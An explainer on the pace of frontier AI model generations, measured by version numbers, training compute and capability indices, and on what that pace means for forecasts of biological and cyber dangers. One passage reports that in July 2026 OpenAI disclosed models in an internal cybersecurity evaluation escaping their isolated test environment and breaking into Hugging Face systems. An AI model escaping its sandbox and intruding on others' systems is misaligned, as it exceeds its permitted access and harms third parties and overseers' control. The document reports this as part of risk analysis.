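# How often new generations of AI models arrive, and what "one or two more turns of the crank" implies for biological and cyber dangers

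## The claim and what it leaves unsaid

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, a "turn of the crank" means one new generation of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, operate other programs. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, and each releases a better one every so often.

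A developer trains such a model in two stages. Pre-training is the first, large training run, on general data. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. The usual measure of effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The image of a crank suits pre-training best, because under the scaling laws a model improves in a fairly regular way as its size, data and compute grow. A developer who increases all three can therefore expect a better model.

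The claim is that dangerous biological or cyber capabilities are "one or two more turns of the crank" away, where a turn takes between 18 months and three years. That puts the danger anywhere from 18 months away, if it takes one short turn, to six years away, if it takes two long ones, a fourfold difference. The estimate also depends on what counts as a generation and which capability would qualify as dangerous, and the claim leaves both unspecified.

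### Where the phrase comes from

The closest match in print comes from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *Former Google CEO AI Warning* (Sherrer, 2024) quotes him on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2024, expecting "two or three more turns of the crank" within five years. He thought each turn would multiply capability by two, three or four, and that together they would make the systems 50 or 100 times more powerful. He was responding to pessimism about AI progress. ITPro's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt rejects claims AI scaling has peaked* recounts press reports from that month of smaller gains than expected in the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

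Schmidt did connect the turns with danger, naming novel viruses and cyberattacks through previously unknown software flaws. But in both Sherrer's account and ITPro's, he doesn't say how many turns it would take to get from the models of 2024 to either danger. The five years refer to general progress, and the dangers are examples of what might come with it.

Repeated searches for the exact words "one or two more turns of the crank" found no speaker or document. A briefer search for the range of 18 months to three years also found no source. Neither the phrase nor the range can safely be attributed to Schmidt or anyone else.

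Schmidt did once forecast something milder in "one or two" generations. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement for a US Senate forum in November 2023, he expected the next one or two generations of language models to make sequential planning possible. He meant that a system could make a series of consistent predictions and so act on a person's behalf over many steps. This forecast has the same form as the claim about danger, and enough time has passed to check it. By January 2026, 26 months later, the participants whose views went into the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) were describing AI systems that plan, carry out and adapt actions over time, though they cautioned that current systems remained constrained. So Schmidt was more or less right. However, the same participants attributed the gain to techniques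 such as reinforcement learning rather than simply to larger models. The number of turns this took therefore depends on whether one counts only bigger pre-training runs or every new release.

### Checking the numbers

Two or three turns in five years would mean one every 20 to 30 months. Earlier in 2024, though, in Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Schmidt had described a shorter cycle, "a new model every year to 18 months", which would fit between three and five turns into five years. Perhaps by "a turn" he meant a larger step made up of several model releases, but he does not say so.

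The choice matters a good deal once someone uses it to convert "one or two more turns" into time:

| Basis for the length of a turn | One turn | Turns in five years | One or two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's interview with Noema | 12–18 months | 3.3–5 | 12–36 months |
| Schmidt on the podcast, as ITPro quotes him | 20–30 months | 2–3 | 20–60 months |
| The range without a known source | 18–36 months | 1.7–3.3 | 18–72 months |

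The unsourced range includes the podcast figure and extends slightly beyond it on both sides. It may be a rounded version of Schmidt's numbers, but there is no evidence of a link.

The capability figures are less consistent. Schmidt's factors allow a total gain of between 4 times (two turns at a factor of two) and 64 times (three turns at a factor of four). His "50 times" is near the top of that range and needs a factor of about 3.7 at each of three turns. His "100 times" would take a factor of about 4.6 per turn over three turns, or 10 per turn over two, both of which exceed his maximum of four.

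The total agrees much better with the interval he gave Noema. Four turns of 15 months fill five years exactly, and at a factor of three each they multiply to 81. The total also agrees with the Senate statement, where Schmidt wrote that the power of models would increase 1,000 to 10,000 times over the next decade. At a steady rate, that is a factor of about 32 to 100 in five years (the square roots of the ten-year figures). He may well have had a long-run growth estimate like this in mind and attached the number of turns to it loosely. He was speaking off the cuff and introduced the total with "let's just say", so it would be unfair to treat his figures as a quantitative model, and nobody should derive a date from them.

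Better arithmetic would not make the factors precise, because a doubling of capability, unlike a doubling of training compute, has no definite meaning until someone names the test used to measure it. A model can double its score on one test while barely improving on another. Schmidt's own description of progress also fits poorly with separate "turns of the crank". He told Noema that there would be no single day of realisation and that abilities would accumulate "every month, every six months and so forth". If so, generations are just a convenient way to count progress, and a dangerous ability could arrive partway through one.

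### The $100 million line

Schmidt came closest to tying a danger to particular models in another podcast that month, 3 Takeaways' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on AI* (2024). He said people in the industry had discussed the misuse of AI in biology at length a few weeks earlier, and their consensus was that models costing less than $100 million could not help produce pathogens. Costlier models, he said, "might" be able to in the future.

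According to Schmidt, the industry had agreed on a reassurance about cheap models, but agreed only that it could not be sure about expensive ones. That gives no number of turns of the crank, and it is not a forecast that the danger would arrive with the first model to cost more than $100 million. Some models had already passed that mark. ITPro reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in July 2024 that training some models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that others then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

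Schmidt called the consensus "today's idea" and explained why it could expire: if the cost of models falls, "we're in trouble". A line drawn in dollars becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because the same money buys a more capable model. For illustration, an ability that costs $500 million to produce in one year may cost $50 million some years later. Many more organisations can then afford to train a model that has it, and some will publish theirs as open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run the trained parameters (the numbers that set the strength of a model's internal connections). In the Noema interview, Schmidt worried that such models go at once to everybody, including governments hostile to the United States, and said that safeguards on them have to be hard to undo. He had already told the Senate in November 2023 that a sophisticated attacker could apparently remove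 the existing safeguards with ease.

### From a danger to a threshold

Price is at best a stand-in for ability. It is more direct to describe the ability in advance and agree on what should happen when a model has it. Schmidt asked for this in his Senate statement, where he said that if a model can do a certain thing, developers should stop and consider how to handle it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by a developer or public body, that triggers stronger safeguards.

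Thresholds for danger within a single field can require very different capabilities. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, gives examples that include a model that dramatically raises the cyber capabilities of a moderately resourced state and a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws. Both are "dangerous cyber capabilities", but a state programme needs much more than flaws and might gain little from a model that is very good at finding them and poor at the rest. If two forecasters said "one more turn" with different thresholds in mind, the same new model could prove one right and the other wrong. Checking either forecast would also require putting a number on "dramatically".

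The danger a model poses depends heavily on whom it helps. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, treats this as the central question of dangerous-capability testing. In its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the evaluator asks what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. For human actors, the measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, and the result can differ considerably from a test of the model alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models working by themselves far outscored individual leading experts on written questions about virology experiments. Yet in a randomised trial with 153 beginners, AI models gave no significant uplift on laboratory tasks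 relevant to producing a virus.

The trial shows that scoring high on a written test and giving real help at the laboratory bench are separate thresholds, which successive models can cross years apart. It does not prove that AI models are harmless in biology, since later models may help more and people with training may gain more than beginners do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google applied a third threshold in 2025, tightening their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. A developer reaches that threshold when it lacks enough evidence of safety, which may happen well before anyone has evidence of the danger itself.

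### What a forecast in turns has to supply

To convert turns into months, a forecaster has to fix six things: the definition of a generation, the interval between generations, the threshold, the number of turns needed to reach it, the starting point of the count, and the access lag, which is the time between the first model with a capability and the wide availability of that capability. "One or two more turns" gives a rough number of turns, and the range of 18 months to three years gives an even rougher interval, but the listener has to supply the other four.

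An interval between generations only makes sense alongside the definition of "generation" behind it. The time between whole version numbers, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, doesn't apply if every notable release counts as a generation, and a large gain per generation belongs with a long interval. Mixing definitions can make a forecast too early or too late. For example, someone who combines the 12 months of a fast release cycle with the fourfold gain of a big generational step will expect the danger far too soon.

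The interval between generations may also change. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and long-standing sceptic, argued in November 2024 that scaling was running out, in which case new generations might keep arriving but improve very little. Schmidt granted that the scaling laws would eventually stop working. In March 2026, in a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said he had still seen no slowing. He also described a belief common in San Francisco that AI systems that improve themselves would bring about superintelligence within two to three years, but added that this self-improvement was not happening yet. If it did happen, past intervals would be a poor guide to later ones.

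The number of turns is the distance between today's best model and the threshold, divided by what one generation adds. Suppose a model has to become ten times better on some agreed measure. With Schmidt's highest factor, four, that takes 1.7 turns, so the second new generation passes the threshold. With his lowest, two, it takes 3.3 turns, so the fourth is the first to pass. Even if the distance and the interval between generations were known exactly, his range of factors would still leave the number of generations needed anywhere from two to four.

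The starting point of the count often matters. If a turn takes 18 months and the current model came out a year ago, the next one is six months away. Forecasts also go out of date when they are repeated unchanged. Someone who said "one or two more turns" in November 2024 and said the same in the autumn of 2026 was repeating it after almost two years, long enough for at least one full turn at either the Noema pace or the shortest interval that the podcast figures imply. Unless the first forecast was wrong, the second should have been for fewer turns. The forecast also depends on whether the count starts from the best model on sale or the best one inside a company, which may be months ahead.

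In late 2023, Schmidt estimated that cheaper, often open models were 18 months to two years behind frontier models. This lag is similar in length to the interval between generations, but it measures how long a capability takes to spread once it exists. An estimate of when a lone terrorist could get a dangerous capability would have to add the lag to the time taken by the turns of the crank, though perhaps nothing need be added for a state that can steal the model from its developer. Schmidt later lost confidence in any fixed lag. In an interview that Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements* transcribes, he said that his opinion on whether the gap was growing or shrinking changed every six months, and that he had invested accordingly.

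In some cases there is no lag to add, because a model can do harm without anyone outside the company that built it having access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS opens its discussion of testing with this incident.

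## Defining a generation and measuring the interval

GPT-4, released in March 2023, brought a new whole version number, a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute and an obvious jump in ability. A forecaster could call it a new generation without saying which of the three changes made it one. These changes no longer arrive together, so the interval between generations now ranges from about seven weeks to almost three years, depending on which change one counts.

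### By version number

A numbered generation begins when a developer releases a model with a new whole number in its name. The dates are public and need no estimating. Most of those below come from the model list of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and each generation starts with its first notable model. Two entries are older than the list. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and Anthropic released the first Claude in March 2023. The two newest dates come from International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), for GPT-6 Astra, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), for Gemini 4. TecAdmin is a small technology site that takes its dates from the developers' pages.

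| Step | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | June 2020 | 14 March 2023 | 33 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 14 March 2023 | 7 August 2025 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2025 | 3 September 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude to Claude 2 | March 2023 | 11 July 2023 | 4 months |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 | 11 July 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 8 months |
| Claude 3 to Claude 4 | 29 February 2024 | 22 May 2025 | 15 months |
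| Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5 | 22 May 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Gemini 1 to Gemini 2 | 13 December 2023 | 11 December 2024 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 | 11 December 2024 | 18 November 2025 | 11 months |
| Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 Argon | 18 November 2025 | 13 October 2026 | 11 months |

Only two of these ten intervals fall between 18 months and three years, and both are OpenAI's. The other eight run from 4 to 15 months. Two and a half years is a reasonable estimate for a turn of the crank based on GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, but Anthropic and Google have never taken that long between whole-number versions. Their record is closer to the cycle of 12 to 18 months that Schmidt described to Noema, and OpenAI took a similar 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6. That single interval is weak evidence that OpenAI has sped up permanently, but 18 months is no longer the minimum for a numbered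 generation.

Measuring the interval also requires a rule about which model in a family starts the generation. Google released the small, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash about two months before Gemini 2.0 Pro. If only the larger models count, and Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November 2026) stands in for a "Pro" model now that Google has dropped the name, the three Gemini intervals become 14, 9 and 12 months instead of 12, 11 and 11. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but Claude Opus 5, the direct successor to Opus 4, came out in late July. Measuring to Opus 5 makes the last Claude interval 14 months. These differences are small, but a month or two can decide whether a forecast of "one more turn by the autumn" came true.

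Companies choose version numbers for their own reasons, and they and the press use the word "generation" even more loosely. When OpenAI moved to a new whole number, it subtitled its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, "A new generation of intelligence", and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes Claude Fable 5.2 as a significant generational step over Fable 5.1, a difference of one decimal point. By that usage, Anthropic released two generations in the five months after Fable 5. OpenAI's own research also counts decimal releases. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, studies customers' behaviour around the release of three "new AI model families" that year: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September.

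Counting each decimal version as a new generation gives a very short interval. Here are OpenAI's main releases after GPT-5, again mostly from Epoch AI's list. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the date of the last one.

| OpenAI model | Release | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
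| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The six gaps that ended in 2026 average 57 days, or about eight weeks. The table leaves out GPT-6.1, which OpenAI released as the cheaper Sol and Terra models but not as an Astra. Including it would shorten the average. Anthropic released its Opus models at a similar pace, with versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 arriving between February and July 2026 at gaps of 70, 42 and 57 days.

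Counting every model, large or small, shortens the interval to about a week. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 44 notable models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between the start of 2026 and 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. Many of the 44 are cheaper or faster versions that do not advance the frontier, so the count measures how busy the companies are, not how quickly ability grows. Old models are also retired quickly; according to TecAdmin, OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the day it would shut GPT-5 down for developers, 16 months after its release.

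### By training compute

A version number shows which of two models is newer, but not how much more effort went into it. Training compute is a better guide to that, and for years it rose in step with OpenAI's numbering. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, a million times the compute used to train GPT-2.

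On this definition, a turn of the crank is a tenfold or a hundredfold rise in training compute, and its length depends on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models is about fivefold a year. The time a step takes is the logarithm of the step divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

- A tenfold step takes log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or 17 months.
- A hundredfold step takes log 100 / log 5 = 2.86 years, or 34 months.

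These are close to 18 months and three years, the short and long ends of the quoted range. The match may be a coincidence, since there is no record of anyone deriving the range from tenfold and hundredfold steps. It also depends on the growth rate. At fourfold growth a year, the two steps would take 20 and 40 months, and at sixfold they would take 15 and 31.

OpenAI's history gives this definition limited support. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, almost exactly the time a hundredfold step should take. However, GPT-3 had come only 16 months after GPT-2, for a step of about the same size, and the later steps fit worse.

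OpenAI's next big increase in compute after GPT-4 came with GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several computing clusters because no single one was big enough. The prices Lockwood lists also suggest a very large model, since GPT-4.5 cost developers 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and 10 times as much for output. The tenfold increase took OpenAI 23 months, compared with the 17 implied by the industry trend of fivefold growth a year. Over that period, the compute used to train OpenAI's largest released model grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

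GPT-4.5 was a turn of the crank in the sense that it used more compute. To check whether it had improved as much as the extra compute should have made it, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Because these models came out so close together, the differences between them should reflect size more than better methods. tmychow found that GPT-4.5 performed on or slightly above the trend, but it did not lead the field. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as "a big disaster".

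GPT-5 then broke the pattern. Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training. That estimate covers only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers also spend compute on experiments, and OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5 did. Compute probably fell between the two models if a forecaster counts only the final run, and probably rose if the forecaster counts the total, though by far less than a hundredfold.

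OpenAI's version numbers don't track the compute used in its final training runs. GPT-4.5 was a full tenfold turn despite its half-step number, and GPT-5 was not a turn at all. Suppose somebody had said in March 2023 that a certain ability was one turn away. That turn was complete in February 2025 if a turn means a tenfold increase in compute, and in August 2025 if it means a new whole version number. If it means a hundredfold increase, the turn was still unfinished when GPT-5 came out. All three definitions are reasonable, so the forecaster could have claimed whichever one fitted.

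GPT-6 may have partly restored the old pattern. Epoch AI expected it to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because it thought OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. OpenAI's launch page attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (alignment means trying to make a model do what people intend). This is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation but doesn't confirm it, because the phrase doesn't specify how much compute was used.

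The definition's main practical weakness is that companies now seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it from prices, speeds and hardware. In *Scaling: The State of Play in AI* (2024), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, divided models into generations by training compute, each a factor of ten above the last. GPT-4 and its rivals, at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, belonged to the second generation, and he expected the third, at 10^26 to 10^27, in 2025 or 2026. In February 2025 he placed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the third generation, but Anthropic told him that it was not in the 10^26 class. The model was good enough to be mistaken for third-generation but had been trained with too little compute to qualify. Mollick's scheme is still a useful record of what people meant by a generation in 2024, when bigger training runs still seemed the obvious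 route to better models.

Anthropic once used a much smaller step. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required new safety tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, the same raw compute counts as twice as much effective compute. At fivefold annual growth in raw compute, a fourfold rise takes about 10 months. If algorithms contribute another factor of three a year (a round assumption), effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the rise takes about 6 months. The policy also called for tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools that a compute count would miss. GPT-5 later showed why that second rule was sensible. The fourfold rule is no longer in force, but it shows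 that the people responsible for safety at Anthropic did not want to wait for even half a turn of the crank before testing again.

### By capability

Since the dangers depend on what models can do, the most relevant definition would count a new generation each time models improve by a fixed amount. This requires a scale that covers both old and new models, which no single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) provides. Tests that suited the models of 2023 are now so easy that every new model gets almost full marks, while those older models would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for this year's.

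The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to each benchmark, so that a model's position on the common scale determines the score to expect from it. In its simplest form the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, meaning the ECI at which a model gets half marks, and a is the steepness of the curve. Take two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150. If the steepness is 0.2, a model at 140 scores 12% and one at 160 scores 88%, so the benchmark separates these two models sharply and is of little use for anything much weaker or stronger. If the steepness is 0.05, the same models score 38% and 62%, and the benchmark stays informative over a far wider range. No single test has to last from GPT-4 to GPT-6. It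 is enough that the tests overlap, much as a surveyor can measure a long road with a short tape.

Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The differences also carry considerable error. GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Its June 2023 update scores 121.9, about four points lower, which could be a real decline or noise. Scores also shift as Epoch AI revises the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from July, lists 13 new benchmarks, seven of which feed into the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the statistical method meant to make the error margins more reliable. A difference of about a point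 between two editions, or two models, means little.

The trend is clear enough over longer periods. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a new record on release between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and June 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year. A separate line through the ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by only 6. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the history at April 2024 instead and found about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. The two analyses differ on when progress sped up and how slow it had been before, but they agree closely on the recent pace, which is the figure forecasters need.

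On this scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points and can serve as the unit for one generation. At 14 to 15 points a year, a step of that size takes 19 to 21 months. The actual step took 29 months because much of it happened at the slower pace. GPT-4's score is uncertain, so the step could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 to 29 points, which widens the interval to between 16 and 25 months. At 6 points a year, a 24-point step would take four years. The length of a capability generation therefore depends on the trend, which has already changed once.

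It has held up since, at least for one model. Epoch AI took its data on 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, and extended the line three months past its last record-setter. The line gave a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. An extrapolation this short isn't a severe test, but it is a fair one, since nobody could have adjusted the line to fit Astra's score.

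Astra's score also shows how much a numbered generation can differ from one defined by capability. It is 16 points above GPT-5's, two-thirds of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, at 162, so about 12 of the 16 points came with the updates from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, and the other 4 with GPT-6. Someone monitoring for dangerous capabilities who waited for GPT-6 before testing again would have missed three-quarters of the improvement.

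It is unclear whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also 24 points. Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 but urges caution with any score from before 2023. When it compared the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 directly, Epoch AI found dramatic gains in both on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time, though it said that no single objective measure of long-term improvement exists. This suggests that GPT-5 was more than a new generation in name, but it doesn't establish that the two steps were equal, because the benchmarks were different.

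A general index can also hide differences between fields. Lee splits the ECI by subject and finds that Astra leads in mathematics, at 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. A forecaster worried about cyberattacks would presumably care more about software than mathematics, and Claude Fable 5.1, made by Anthropic, was the best model for software in September 2026. A high ECI also does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two that then topped the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's offices in November. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

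### Time at the top

One could also say that a new capability generation starts whenever a model beats the best so far, by any margin. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Lee's finding that GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Of the models that led after GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 lasted longest, at just over three months.

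If we count Claude 3 Opus as the first of the 17 new leaders and Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, as the last, Epoch AI's model list shows that the 16 completed stays in the lead lasted from 16 to 104 days, with a median of 48. Only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model, for example GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro, so "changed hands" slightly overstates how contested the lead was.

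Most of the changes were small. Together, the changes raised the record by 36 points, an average of about two each, and four raised it by less than one. GPT-5 Pro's margin over GPT-5 was 0.3 points, far smaller than the error in its score. Some of these leaders may never have been better than the models they displaced. The lead changed ten times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so a forecaster who counts each new leader as a turn is using a unit about a tenth the size of the usual one.

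The pace has since been somewhat irregular. No model released in the two months after Fable 5 beat its score, but Fable 5.1 and Astra both did around the start of September. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Results also depend on the index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* uses a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.2 took the lead in November from Gemini 4 Carbon rather than from an OpenAI model.

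### Choosing a definition

The intervals under the various definitions, as they stood in December 2026, differ by a factor of more than 20:

| What counts as one turn | Interval | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| A new whole number from OpenAI | 33, 29 and 13 months | Release dates |
| A new whole number from Anthropic | 4, 8, 15 and 13 months | Release dates |
| A new whole number from Google | 12, 11 and 11 months | Release dates |
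| A new main release from OpenAI, decimals included | 4 to 11 weeks in 2026 | Release dates |
| A tenfold rise in training compute | 17 months | Arithmetic, at fivefold growth a year |
| A hundredfold rise in training compute | 34 months | Arithmetic, at fivefold growth a year |
| A fourfold rise in effective compute | 6 to 10 months | Arithmetic, with an assumed rate of better algorithms |
| A gain of 24 ECI points | 19 to 21 months | Arithmetic, at 14 to 15 points a year |
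| A new leader on the ECI | 7 weeks (median) | Release dates and scores |

Capability is the best of these units for forecasting when a danger will arrive, and the ECI captures gains from updates between whole-number versions, where much of the recent progress has been. But the ECI is a general measure, so scores from the relevant field, such as tests of virology or of finding software flaws, are better when a forecaster has them. The ECI is then useful only for judging the overall pace.

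Compute is a useful measure for questions about resources, such as how many chips and how much electricity the next generation will need, who can afford to train it, or when a model will cross a legal limit set in FLOP. Since GPT-5, it is no longer a good proxy for capability, at least when only the final training run is counted.

Version numbers are the easiest to check afterwards, which makes them good for bets and for holding people to their predictions. The forecast has to name the developer, and preferably the model line, as "before GPT-7" does. "Before the next generation" can't be tested, because journalists and companies use "generation" for any release from a decimal-point update upwards.

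The short intervals are the relevant ones for deciding how often to test models or review safeguards. A laboratory or government body that repeated its tests only at each new whole-number version would have tested OpenAI's models twice between August 2025 and December 2026, while the company put out nine main releases.

Older statements about "turns" need to be interpreted in light of the model releases of their time. When Schmidt spoke of two or three more turns in November 2024, OpenAI's latest whole-number step had taken 33 months and used a hundred times the compute, so he may well have had a large, slow step in mind. As of December 2026, the latest such step had taken 13 months and added two-thirds as much capability as the one before. A speaker with that step in mind would be describing a shorter wait and a smaller change with the same words.

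## Finding what sets the interval

OpenAI took 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6, but a data centre large enough to train a frontier model can take two or three years to build. Developers work on several generations at once, so the interval between new models can be much shorter than the time it takes to make each one.

### Money, buildings and power

Work on a new generation of models starts with raising money, long before training. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Raising the money took months rather than years. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders have committed nearly $50 billion to the plan since the announcement, arranging much of it in early 2026.

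The financing also overlapped with the later stages. The lenders supplied about $15.2 billion for five data centres before construction began. They are releasing another $34.5 billion for chips in roughly 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

Construction takes much longer. Companies describe a data centre's size by its power, and one gigawatt (GW) would supply around a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its site in Tennessee, which Epoch AI expected to pass a gigawatt in February 2026. The site probably missed that date by at least a month, because Epoch AI later estimated that in early April it had only half the computing capacity due there in July, which suggests well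 under a gigawatt. Epoch AI also first expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully running by September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts completion in the second quarter of 2028. A change of plan could explain part of the difference.

Developers can start using a large data center site before it is finished, because it opens building by building. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between the completion of a building's roof and its first working computers. According to Epoch AI's summary page *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

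Earlier generations needed no construction at all. Epoch AI has estimated how the wait grows with the sum a developer invests in computing:

| Investment | What the developer has to wait for | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
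| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. The estimates are for typical projects, and a determined company can beat them, as xAI did when it built the first Colossus in 122 days.

### Chips

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, began production shipments of its newest platform, Vera Rubin, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the largest cloud companies had the new systems working in about a month, half the time the previous platform took. So installing the chips once they arrive adds little to the interval between model generations.

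Getting them may take longer. *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, relays industry talk that a shortage of HBM4, the fast memory that Vera Rubin uses, has pushed large-scale deliveries from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027. This and Nvidia's account of a record-breaking launch can both be true, because Vera Rubin's $20 billion was still less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter.

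The following step looks less certain. It depends on Kyber, a large cabinet designed to make many Rubin Ultra chips work as one unit. Without it, Nvidia has no proven way to go beyond the size of its current cabinet. In July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cited the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which blamed a circuit-board problem for the delay. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that the company did not address the Kyber report. In November, Nvidia again called the roadmap "on track".

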